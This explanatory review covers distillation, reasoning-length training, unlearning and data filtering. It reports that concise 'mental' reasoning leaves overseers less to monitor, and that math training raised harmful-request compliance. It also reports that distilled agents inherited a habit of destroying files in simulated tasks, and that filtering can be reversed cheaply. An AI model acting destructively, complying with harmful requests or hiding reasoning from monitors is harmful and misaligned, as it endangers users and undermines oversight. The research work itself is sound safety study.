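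One AIME problem asks how many ways there are to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the two numbers read across add up to 999 and the three numbers read down add up to 99. The self-distilled model worked out that the two digits in each column must add up to 9. It then counted ten possibilities per column and answered 1,000, having dropped the condition that the digits in the top row must add up to 8. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning kept checking its work, used both conditions and gave the right answer, 45.

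To test whether losing these words lowers accuracy, the researchers ran ordinary reinforcement learning again but penalized the ten words, even in correct answers. The model's answers became shorter and its accuracy fell, though less than with self-distillation. This is better evidence than a correlation, but penalizing any ten common words might disrupt a model's reasoning. A second run that penalized equally common but neutral words would help rule that out. The researchers also asked the teacher to express more doubt. It used about 31 of the words per answer instead of nine, but the student's accuracy still fell substantially.

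DLER's results are compatible with this explanation, even though it also removed most expressions of doubt. Liu and colleagues counted a slightly different list of words, including "but" and "however", in answers to the 2024 AIME. The average fell from 207 per answer to 51, with no loss of accuracy, but the answers became shorter by about the same proportion, so the rate stayed at about 16 per 1,000 tokens. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the rate fell by two thirds, from 14 per 1,000 tokens to under five. A model may be able to reason more briefly without harm if it keeps expressing doubt at the same rate.

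### Why chemistry improved and mathematics did not

Earlier researchers had found that self-distillation made answers both shorter and more accurate in chemistry and programming. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the test questions resembled the training questions. The 2,400 chemistry questions were of only six types, such as balancing a reaction or calculating a molecular weight, and the test used the same six. In programming, the model was trained and tested on the same 131 problems. In mathematics, it was trained on about 14,000 varied problems and tested on new ones from other sources.

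To check this, the researchers trained another model on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly raised the model's score on the training problems and made its answers up to eight times shorter. With 512 problems, self-distillation fell behind ordinary reinforcement learning. On new problems, self-distillation hurt performance most when the training set was smallest, while ordinary reinforcement learning did better with each larger set.

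In this experiment, a gain in efficiency made the model less general. The model became faster and more accurate on the problems it was trained on, but worse at others. Testing it only on familiar problems would have shown only the improvement.

Shorter reasoning doesn't always have this effect. *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) describes a training method that made answers to graduate-level science questions 51% shorter, although the questions differed from the training data in format and content. The resulting model was also more accurate than models trained with the other methods tested. Apriel-Reasoner also maintained its accuracy on such questions, without any training on science. Both models learned from rewards for their own answers, not by copying a teacher that had seen the solution.

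### Whether the most advanced models would behave the same way

These experiments used open models with between 1.5 and 15 billion parameters, and there are reasons to expect larger models to lose less accuracy. When Kim and colleagues applied on-policy self-distillation to two Qwen3 models, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME fell by 45.9%, while the 8-billion-parameter model's fell by 12.1%. However, the score of a 7-billion-parameter model from another family fell by 40.7%, so a model's earlier training may matter as much as its size.

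The companies that build the most advanced models also have private sets of training problems, which may be hard enough to prevent the loss of accuracy that NVIDIA's researchers saw in their strongest model. But those models have already had a great deal of reinforcement learning, so training that makes a weaker model both briefer and more accurate may improve their accuracy less.

Newer models seem to need less written reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A model with this ability could probably leave out more of its reasoning trace than a small model can. But the test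 doesn't show whether the ability came from training for brevity or from a broader improvement.

Shorter traces also give human readers less to check, and reasoning text is one of the main things overseers review to catch a misbehaving AI agent, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

### When brevity is free and what the savings can buy

The company with the tax model could probably shorten the model's answers with little loss of accuracy if the model found its own short solutions and the length penalty were relaxed on hard questions. If customers ask the same few kinds of question, even self-distillation might work well, as it did in chemistry. But the model might then do worse when a customer has an unusual business.

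Narrowing a model this way wouldn't necessarily make it safer. Suppose training shortens the earlier flaw-finding model's reasoning by 80% but halves its success rate, from 2% of serious attempts to 1%. An attacker who pays by the token can then make five attempts for the price of one, which gives a 4.9% chance of finding a flaw if the attempts are independent. If the attacker can check results quickly, the model with shorter reasoning is more useful unless its success rate falls by about as much as its cost.

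## Distillation experiments: how much general ability a small model inherits

The company with the tax model could also keep its large model unchanged and use distillation to train a much smaller, cheaper one to do the same work. The smaller model might inherit only the large model's skill at tax, or much of its general ability as well.

### How a student learns from a teacher

A student can learn to imitate text the teacher has written, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, or it can learn to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. The table below uses invented numbers to show the difference for the word that follows "For the headache, she took some".

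| Next word | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| aspirin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| ibuprofen | 30% | 30% | 1% |
| water | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| carpet | 1% | 1% | 30% |

Suppose the teacher writes "aspirin". When a student copies text, its penalty is −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability it gave the teacher's word. Both students gave "aspirin" 50%, so both get a penalty of 0.69, even though Student B gave "carpet" 30%. When a student matches probabilities, its penalty is the sum of −*p* ln(*q*) over all possible words, where *p* is the teacher's probability for each word. That penalty is 1.07 for Student A, the lowest possible with this teacher, and 2.06 for Student B, so a single example is enough to start correcting Student B's mistake.

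A small model trained on the teacher's text would eventually learn the same thing, because the teacher would write "ibuprofen" in about 30% of its replies. But estimating that share to within about three percentage points would take more than 200 replies to the same prompt. Someone who can see only the teacher's text has to use this slower method.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes text and the teacher scores it. This corrects the student in situations that its own mistakes lead to and that might never appear in the teacher's polished answers.

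This method can also make a student slower. *SimpleOPD* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used a teacher that can write more than 100,000 tokens about one problem. The students' answers grew longer until many ran over the length limit before reaching a conclusion. The researchers largely prevented this by penalizing a student for moving too far from its original probabilities and by ignoring the teacher's scores on the tokens that end an answer.

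### Predicting how good a student will be

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) looked for a scaling law, a fitted formula that would predict a student's quality before training. They trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens. They measured each model's loss on new text, which is the average of −ln(*q*) over the tokens, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions.

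For a model that learns from ordinary text, the formula is:

*L* = *E* + (*A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β)^γ

Here *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that remains however large the model is, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to their results. The formula for a student has a similar form:

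*L*ₛ = *L*ₜ + *g* × (*A*/*N*ₛ^α + *B*/*D*ₛ^β)^γ

The teacher's loss, *L*ₜ, replaces *E*, and the constants have new values. The rest of the formula is the student's shortfall, which shrinks as the student gets more weights or tokens. The teacher's size and training tokens affect the student only through the teacher's loss. A small teacher trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly should therefore produce equally good students if their losses are the same.

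The factor *g* depends on how the teacher compares with the student:

*g* = *L*ₜ^(−*c*₀) × (1 + (*L*ₜ/(*d*₁*L*₀))^(1/*f*₁))^(−*c*₁*f*₁)

*L*₀ is the loss the student would have reached by training on the same amount of ordinary text, and the other letters are again positive constants. The formula matched the measured losses to within about 1%.

The factor *g* grows as the teacher's loss falls, so making the teacher stronger can stop helping the student. As an invented example, suppose the teacher's loss falls from 2.6 to 2.4 and then to 2.2, while the student's shortfall grows from 0.10 to 0.15 and then to 0.40. The student's loss improves from 2.70 to 2.55 but then worsens to 2.60. Busbridge and colleagues observed this "capacity gap" in their experiments. As teachers improved, their probabilities became harder for students to match, and eventually this outweighed the benefit of a better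 teacher.

Distillation gave a lower loss than ordinary training only if the teacher already existed or had other uses, and the student's training stayed below a certain amount of data or computation. That limit was higher for larger students. With enough data, ordinary training always caught up. Running the teacher also takes computation. By the usual rule of thumb, training a student with 1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁰ operations. A teacher with 7 billion weights would need another 1.4 × 10²¹ to process the same tokens, more than twice as many as the student's training.

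Distillation at this stage is therefore mainly a way to reach, with less compute, the ability that a model of the same size could have reached anyway. It improves efficiency and access more than capability. But the scaling law covers only a student's loss in predicting English web pages, and two students with the same loss could differ in the range of tasks they do well.

Other evidence suggests that students inherit broad ability when they learn from broad text. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports an experiment in which distillation made a student 0.3% worse at predicting text like its training data, but 1.6% better at predicting other, carefully selected text and 0.7% better on a set of tasks. The largest improvement in any experiment was 8.9% on the other text, compared with 4.3% on text like the training data.

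### Small students that learn one subject

A developer who wants a narrow model would train it on narrower data. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scale or Reason?*, using a teacher model that can answer with or without a reasoning trace. They had it answer the same prompts both ways, then trained one group of student models on the plain answers and another on the answers with traces. The students were base models (pre-trained only) with 0.5 to 14 billion weights.

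When the training data covered many subjects, the traces helped a great deal. A student with 3 billion weights that learned from traces scored 55.4% on open-ended mathematics, while a student with 14 billion weights that learned from plain answers scored 53.6%. But the smaller student did not necessarily need less computing to run, because students that learned from traces wrote answers about 7 to 15 times as long. At seven times the length, the smaller student would need 1.5 times as much computing per answer as the larger one. Boizard and colleagues found that, for a given amount of computing, a larger student that learned from plain answers usually did as well or better.

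Student models can also be trained on a random mix of reasoning traces and plain answers. When between a quarter and half of the examples had traces, the students became more accurate at mathematics but still answered briefly.

The researchers also trained students on mathematics alone. The table below shows how many percentage points higher or lower students scored when they learned from traces rather than from plain answers to the same problems.

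| Student's weights | Open-ended mathematics | General multiple choice | General open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | −5.3 | −14.9 | −23.6 |
| 1.5 billion | +3.2 | −8.1 | −12.5 |
| 3 billion | +12.0 | −0.5 | −11.2 |
| 7 billion | +14.0 | +6.6 | −6.1 |
| 14 billion | +14.9 | +8.7 | −1.6 |

Training on reasoning examples produced a 3-billion-weight model that was much better at mathematics but much worse at tasks such as answering questions about a passage. At 14 billion weights, the disadvantage on those tasks almost disappeared. The largest student model scored 90.3% on general multiple-choice questions after reasoning training on mathematics alone, and 90.4% after training on more than four times as many examples from many subjects.

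The table shows that the same narrow training had very different side effects in small and large models. It compares the two students only with each other, so it can't show whether either lost abilities it had before that training.

A developer can also partly control how narrow a student becomes by choosing how specialized its teacher is. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) describes a student with 8 billion weights that learned from different versions of a science model. The version specialized most freely for one task produced the best student at that task, but that student became much worse at others. A version specialized under tighter constraints still raised the student's score on the task by 13.4 points and did far less damage to its performance on other tasks.

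### Whether skill at mathematics carries over

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 open models trained to reason, mostly through mathematics. They compared each model's scores with those of the model it was built from, calculating the average percentage change separately for mathematics, for other reasoning tasks such as coding and science, and for tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions.

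The transferability index is the change in a model's score on one of the other groups of tasks, divided by the change in its mathematics score, times 100. If a model's scores rise by 50% in mathematics and by 10% in other reasoning, its index for other reasoning is 20. A negative index means that the model improved at mathematics but got worse at the other tasks.

The main comparison included nine models trained by supervised fine-tuning, usually on a stronger model's answers, and six trained by reinforcement learning. Eight of the nine fine-tuned models had a positive index for other reasoning tasks, but all nine had a negative index for tasks that need little reasoning. All six reinforcement learning models had a positive index for other reasoning tasks, and five also had a positive index for tasks that need little reasoning.

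Some of this difference may come from the starting models. All six models in the reinforcement learning group started as base models. Seven of the nine in the other group started from models that could already follow instructions well, so they had more of that ability to lose.

Huan and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems, one by imitating a larger model's correct solutions and the other by reinforcement learning. The average mathematics score rose from 27.7% to 49.8% with imitation and to 53.8% with reinforcement learning. On tasks that need little reasoning, the average score fell from 45.7% to 21.1% with imitation but rose to 53.2% with reinforcement learning.

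Copying also raised the average score on four tests of other kinds of reasoning from 30.2% to 45.3%, but nearly all of that gain came from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 68.6%. On the other three tests, the average rose by only about one point with copying, compared with more than nine with reinforcement learning.

The copying model seems to have learned a writing style and used it where it didn't belong. In one response to a request for a resignation email, it used 158 tokens that the original model would have ranked differently, many of them words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". The model trained by reinforcement learning used 14 such tokens.

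### How longer training changed the result

The copying model in that experiment was trained for only one and a half passes through its examples. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model for eight passes through 20,480 correct solutions to mathematics problems, all with long reasoning traces. The table gives average scores from three training runs.

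| Test | Before training | After a quarter of a pass | After one pass | After eight passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 77.8% | 68.2% | 90.6% | 95.3% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 37.5% | 15.5% | 42.0% | 54.5% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 41.8% | 29.3% | 46.1% | 63.4% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.2% | 35.6% | 58.2% | 68.4% |

After one pass through the mathematics training data, the model was worse at following instructions than before and only slightly better at programming. After eight passes, it had improved on everything in the table.

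The model seems to have learned to write long answers before it learned to use the extra text. After a quarter of a pass through the training data, its average answer to a science question had grown from about 1,000 tokens to 23,000, while accuracy had fallen. By the end of training, the average was down to 9,000 tokens and accuracy was far above its original level.

More training isn't always better. When Ren and colleagues doubled the number of passes and made larger changes to the weights at each step, scores eventually fell in many fields, including mathematics.

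The examples also had to be good. Short human-written solutions of mixed quality to the same problems lowered the model's programming score from 37.5% to 20.4%. Worked examples of a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, such as (7 − 4) × 8 = 24, raised it to 43.8%. The game teaches nothing about programming, so the model probably learned general habits such as checking a result and going back after a mistake. The model became slightly worse at following instructions.

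Ren and colleagues also compared copying with reinforcement learning on the same problems. Copying did better, scoring 55.1% on programming against at most 44.0%, the opposite of the earlier result. But their reinforcement learning seems to have worked poorly, since the model reached at most 19.7% on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, while Huan and colleagues reached 55.7% by reinforcement learning with the same base model. Together, the studies suggest that gains in mathematics can extend to other fields with either method if the training goes well.

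### Why the starting model matters

Ren and colleagues trained four models of different sizes from one family on the same mathematics data. The table shows how each model's scores changed, in percentage points.

| Model's weights | Mathematics | Programming | Following instructions | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | −2.7 | −2.1 | −1.3 | −4.9 |
| 4 billion | +15.4 | +3.8 | −1.5 | +23.3 |
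| 8 billion | +13.3 | +1.9 | +1.8 | +11.0 |
| 14 billion | +17.3 | +17.6 | +4.7 | +21.5 |

The smallest model got slightly worse at all four, and the largest gained the most on three of them. In programming, the 14-billion-weight model differed sharply from the others. The science results are less regular. The 4-billion-weight model started at 14.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so part of its large gain may come from learning to give an answer in the right form.

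A model's size only roughly predicts how much it can learn from such training. A 20-billion-weight model from another family started out weaker at mathematics than the 8-billion-weight model. Training on the number game raised its mathematics score by less than one point, compared with nearly 11 for the smaller model. Ren and colleagues suggest that a model can apply general habits of reasoning to a new subject only if it already knows enough about that subject.

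Unwanted habits can spread in the same way. After eight passes through the mathematics solutions, the 14-billion-weight model fully complied with 53.7% of a set of harmful requests, up from 20.0%. A copy that learned from the same solutions without the reasoning traces complied with 23.3%. The model trained with traces often justified helping in its reasoning, for instance on the grounds that an answer would serve educational purposes. Training on mathematics therefore changed a propensity unrelated to mathematics. These were base models without the safety training that a released model would have had, so the change might be larger or smaller in a commercial product.

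### Which results apply to a capable model

Small student models can be narrow, but narrow training has wider effects in a model that already knows more. In experiments by Boizard and colleagues and by Ren and colleagues, training in mathematics helped most widely in the strongest models. Someone who wants to improve a capable general model at one task should therefore give those models' results the most weight.

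Recent work on on-policy distillation also suggests that training a model on one subject can improve it in others. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a student model that learned only mathematics from a smaller expert model. The student's score on graduate-level science rose from 38.9% to 54.4%, above the expert's own 51.8%, so it can't simply have copied the expert's knowledge of science. The student's score for following instructions hardly changed. *SimOPD* (2026) also reports gains on three tests outside mathematics with every distillation method it compared.

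The gains may be smaller in models that already reason well. He and colleagues used about 4,500 mathematical proof problems to train Intern-S2-Preview, a model of about 30 billion weights. Its score on proofs rose from 21.7% to 44.5%, but its scores on four science tests rose by only 0.3 to 3.3 points, which might partly be chance. The largest relative gain was on research questions, from 1.7% to 5.0%. On a physics test, the student's score rose from 38.6% to 41.1%, compared with 35.0% for its teacher.

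The leading commercial models probably contain much more knowledge than any of these student models. That could help new training improve a wider range of their abilities, but they may also have less to gain from it. Experiments on models with up to about 30 billion weights can't show which effect is stronger in the leading models.

These studies didn't test whether lessons in mathematics make a model better at something dangerous, such as breaking into computers. The closest skill they measured was programming, which improved by 17 points in the 14-billion-weight model even though none of the lessons covered it. If training in tax law teaches similar habits of careful reasoning, the company's large model might also become a better programmer. A small student that learned only plain answers about tax would be less likely to improve at programming, but would also have less general knowledge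 for unusual customer cases.

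## Experiments on keeping dangerous abilities and habits out of a model

A developer may want a model to be good at useful work without being good at anything dangerous. The company with the tax model, for example, might want it to know tax law and everyday facts but be unable to help anyone make a biological weapon or break into a network. Researchers have tried to remove unwanted abilities from finished models and to prevent new models from acquiring them.

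### Why unlearning often hides an ability

Unlearning means training a finished model to lose an ability. One method, gradient difference, reverses ordinary training on examples of the unwanted ability, so the model gets worse at predicting them. It also continues ordinary training on other examples to preserve the model's other skills. The model soon fails tests of the unwanted ability, but the method changes the weights only enough to change the model's output. Much of what the model learned can remain in the weights, and a little more training can restore the ability.

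Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* with a network of 100 million weights. They trained it on equal amounts of English and Korean text, using Korean as a stand-in for a dangerous ability. They trained a second network, the "oracle", on the English text alone. Then they trained the bilingual network to match the oracle's probabilities in both languages, until the two networks' outputs hardly differed.

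Judging by its output, the bilingual network no longer knew Korean, but when the researchers trained it and the oracle on Korean text, the bilingual network learned the language much faster. The same thing happened when they tried to remove multiplication and division from a network while keeping addition and subtraction. Testing a model's answers therefore can't show whether unlearning has removed an ability. To find out, researchers have to retrain the model and see how quickly the ability returns.

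### Distilling the model into a fresh student

Lee and colleagues also trained a student with random starting weights to imitate the oracle. This student learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle, because its weights had never contained any Korean.

A developer with a real model has no oracle to imitate, so the researchers used three ordinary unlearning methods to suppress the ability in the original model, then distilled each resulting model into a randomly initialized student of the same size. In nearly every case, the students relearned the ability much more slowly than their teachers, and some were almost as slow as a model that had never been trained on the unwanted data.

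The result depended on how well the first step had worked. In arithmetic, the best method left the teacher 80% accurate at addition and subtraction and 1.3% accurate at multiplication and division. Another method left the teacher 62% and 6.8% accurate, and the student trained from that teacher relearned multiplication and division more easily.

The unlearning step needed labeled examples amounting to less than 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering the data would mean labeling all of it. But training a new student from scratch takes a lot of computing. To reduce this cost, Lee and colleagues developed a method called UNDO, which only partly resets the student:

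new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × random noise

Here α (alpha) sets how much of the old model to erase, and β (beta) sets the size of the noise. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.2 plus a small random number. Distillation then repairs the student, usually until it recovers at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the skills the developer wants to keep. A larger α makes the unwanted ability harder to relearn, but the repair takes more computing. At the strongest setting, a model treated with UNDO resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and took 60% to 80% as much computing.

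The results were less impressive when Lee and colleagues tried to remove knowledge related to biological weapons and cyberattacks from Gemma-2-2B, a released model with 2 billion weights. UNDO made the model relearn this knowledge more slowly, but its score on a broad knowledge test fell by an average of 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspected that the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training. A company with more computing power could test whether a longer repair works better.

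A company that already plans to distill its large model into a cheaper one could do the unlearning first at little extra cost. The distillation run would then produce a model that is both more efficient and less dangerous.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer can also filter the training data so that a model never learns a dangerous ability. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared models with 6.9 billion weights, trained on 550 billion tokens with and without text on the biology most relevant to weapons. The stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a technical list, about 8% of documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a small language model to check the flagged documents in the final stage and restore the harmless ones. This check took less than 1% as much computing as training.

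The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless. A model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, so they made harder versions. In one, the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores for general knowledge, common sense and reading did not noticeably drop.

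The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens about the missing topics. That was more than ten times what models with safeguards added after training could withstand. But 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the original training data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimated that someone with a suitable dataset could reverse the filtering for less than $100 of computing.

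The dataset may be the harder part to get. O'Brien and colleagues noted that the texts and test questions they used cost an earlier team more than $200,000 to produce, and that truly dangerous information would probably be harder to collect. Filtering therefore protects better against someone who has computers but little expertise than against a well-funded laboratory.

Filtering has another weakness, which an attacker can exploit without retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well, so a model that can search the web could look up much of what it never learned. Circuit breaking, a form of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, could prevent the models from using the abstracts this way. But none of the researchers' safeguards withstood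 an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

O'Brien and colleagues argued that a model adds little danger when its user could do the same search. This argument seems less convincing for a very capable model, which might understand and combine papers that the user could not. Filtering removes facts but leaves the general ability to use them, so it may protect less as models become better at learning from what they read.

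### Whether filtering works better in larger models

Later experiments used smaller models than *Deep Ignorance* did, but trained them in several sizes to see how results changed with size. The largest model in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) had 1.8 billion weights. The researchers treated medicine as the dangerous subject and biology as a related subject to keep. They hid individual tokens rather than removing whole documents. In a doctor's biography, for example, they could hide a passage about treating a disease and keep the rest.

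With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 as much computation. With whole-document filtering, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 as much. Token filtering also lowered scores on two medical exams to around chance, without noticeable losses in biology or other subjects. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

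Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. They suggested that small models learn mostly general features of language, which other text can teach just as well. Larger models learn more subject-specific features, so they lose more when a developer removes a subject.

Roland and colleagues also developed GRAM, a method for removing subjects from a model after training. It gives the model small additional modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialized programming language. Training on virology always updates the virology module but updates the shared weights only part of the time. The developer can later remove that module for ordinary customers and keep it for a trusted laboratory. One training run produced roughly the same results as five separate filtered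 models.

Modules also helped when half the training data had no labels. Filtered models then did as well on the excluded subjects as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training, while GRAM models did only as well as one 60% of the way through. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports a similar advantage for a related method when labels contain errors, which no developer can avoid when labeling billions of documents.

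Filtering is also common in specialized biology models. Maiwald and colleagues removed virus proteins from the training data of protein models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. As the models grew, the filtered versions improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in virus proteins, and 99% as much for other proteins. The safeguard therefore worked better in larger models, but anyone with the removed protein sequences could undo it cheaply. Retraining on them restored the lost performance and cost at most about $80 for the largest model.

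In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make retraining harder. They filtered medical text out of ordinary training, but after every 50 ordinary steps they used some of it for one step of reversed training. A model with about 1 billion weights then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is 20 times as much, but only about 0.01% of the model's original training data.

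The side effects were fairly small. The model's loss on correct answers was higher than an unfiltered model's by 4.09 for medical questions, 0.59 for biology and 0.16 for other subjects. This suggests that developers can weaken a model's knowledge of one subject while mostly preserving its knowledge of closely related ones. None of these experiments tested whether a model as large as today's leading systems would behave the same way.

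### Habits that pass through harmless data

Filtering seems to work less well for habits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is more effective against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower behaviors. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a model can be rude or comply with a harmful request without any special knowledge. Removing rude text may also make it harder for a model to recognize rudeness. Filtering out facts doesn't seem to have a similar drawback, since Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did.

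A model can even pick up a habit from data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud's team told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers sometimes developed the same obsession. The effect appeared mainly when the teacher and student had started as the same model.

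*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) tested whether a more dangerous habit could spread in this way. The researchers trained a teacher model with 8 billion weights to delete files and accounts, using 150 tasks where deletion was the right response. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for harmless tasks, such as recording test results. The researchers threw out every plan that named a destructive tool or contained words such as "delete", "remove" or "wipe", and trained a copy of the original model on the rest.

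The researchers tested this student on 100 tasks where deletion was possible but unnecessary, such as dealing with a suspicious file. In one version, the student had to commit to a plan at once. In another, it could investigate first, and its actions changed a simulated system. They also trained two comparison students, whose teachers had learned either random harmless tasks or reversible actions such as archiving a file.

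| Model | Chose a destructive action first in its plan | Destroyed something in the simulated system |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the teacher trained on random tasks | 16.4% | 5.4% |
| Student of the teacher trained on reversible actions | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the teacher trained to delete | 35.5% | 33.9% |

The comparison students also made more destructive plans than the original model, probably because the training taught them to commit to one action immediately. Most of this increase disappeared when they could investigate first. The student of the destructive teacher still destroyed something in about a third of the simulated tasks, so it had probably inherited the teacher's habit as well.

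The size of the effect is uncertain. In the planning test, three students trained in the same way chose destructive actions 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of the time. When the teacher and student came from different model families, the rate rose by 9.3 percentage points, less than the 15.2-point rise for the student whose teacher had learned random tasks. This is weak evidence that the habit can pass between unrelated models.

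Stricter checking of the data didn't help. Dang and colleagues had another language model check 1,200 plans that had passed the filter for any hint of destruction. It flagged one plan, and removing it did not lower the average rate of destructive choices. The filter's selection of plans may itself have carried information, because it rejected between 39% and 84% of the destructive teacher's plans but almost none of the comparison teachers'. But the habit also spread in models with 14 and 32 billion weights, where the filter kept most of the data.

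Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the problem. The student scored 65.7% on a broad knowledge test and 73.2% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 68.4% and 70.4% for the original model. It also usually obeyed when the instructions forbade deletion. To find the problem, a developer would have had to test the student on tasks where the instructions left open whether to delete.

Different starting points may explain why these results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that distillation does not pass unwanted abilities on to the student. Lee and colleagues used students with random weights, while Dang and colleagues mostly used copies of the teacher's original model. Training such a copy on the teacher's output may move its weights in the same direction as the teacher's, and so reproduce habits that don't appear in the text. If so, a student with random weights would be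 safer, though it would cost more to train.

Whether the habit spreads may also depend on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Dang and colleagues used LoRA throughout, so their experiments can't show whether the habit would spread as easily when a developer retrains the whole model.

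### Narrow training that changes behavior broadly

Training on a narrow task can also give a model broader bad habits. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven, since some questions bring it out much more than others.

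Zhang and colleagues varied the learning schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow task just as well without the wider change, but found no strong example of this. They also compared the model's internal activity before and after training. Training tended to shift this activity in similar directions for training prompts and unrelated test questions, which may help explain why the behavior spread.

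The model's activity before training also helped predict how it would answer particular questions afterwards, so a developer might be able to work out which questions to test most carefully.

A developer who fine-tunes a model for accuracy at one task therefore has to check its behavior on other tasks. If the tax company's training examples included tricks for hiding income, the model might become less honest about other subjects too. Harmless examples can also change behavior. In the distillation experiments, training on mathematics made a model comply with harmful requests more often.

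### When useful and dangerous skills overlap

Withholding facts from a model is easier than withholding a skill it also needs for useful work. A programmer checking whether a program can safely handle a very long name has to trace what the program does with it, and so does an attacker looking for a flaw. Removing every text that teaches this kind of reasoning would also make the model worse at programming.

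There is some overlap even in biology. Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering out virus data did less harm to predictions of virus proteins' stability than to predictions of how well they function. This may be because a model can learn more about stability than about function from other proteins.

Roland and colleagues did remove cybersecurity as a subject, but they tested this by measuring how well the model predicted research papers about it. A model can know little of that literature and still be good at finding flaws in code. They warned that it may be impossible to cleanly separate a dangerous skill from useful ones when they overlap heavily.

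Evidence from Anthropic's models is mixed. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview on security tasks, and that the model's skill at them came from training in coding, reasoning and working independently. If so, improving these general skills was enough to make the model dangerous.

Beren (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, doubted this and suspected that Anthropic had used reinforcement learning on cyberattacks. Such training would be practical, because a computer can check whether an attack worked. If Beren is right, developers could limit the skill by leaving out that training. But this is only a suspicion, and outsiders can't see the training data to check it.

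Anthropic later experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" cyber abilities while training Claude Opus 4.7, according to ITPro. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi described the resulting model as more capable than Opus 4.6 overall but about as good at cyber tasks. This suggests that general improvement doesn't always bring an equal gain in cyber skill, at least from one version to the next.

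A later attempt was less successful. Anthropic did not specifically train Claude Opus 5 for cyber tasks, but its cyber abilities still exceeded those of Opus 4.8, which the company thought was probably due to general improvement. In one test, according to Quartz (2026), Opus 5 found flaws 79.4% of the time, compared with 80% for the more powerful Mythos 5. But Opus 5 turned them into working attacks in only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

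Learning to program well may therefore also teach a model to find flaws, while exploiting them takes additional skill. A developer might be able to limit a model's ability to exploit flaws and keep its ability to find them, which defenders also need. But Mythos 5 and Opus 5 differ in more than their cyber training, so the gap could have other causes.

The gap between the two model lines also closed quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the card. General progress, cyber training or both could explain this.

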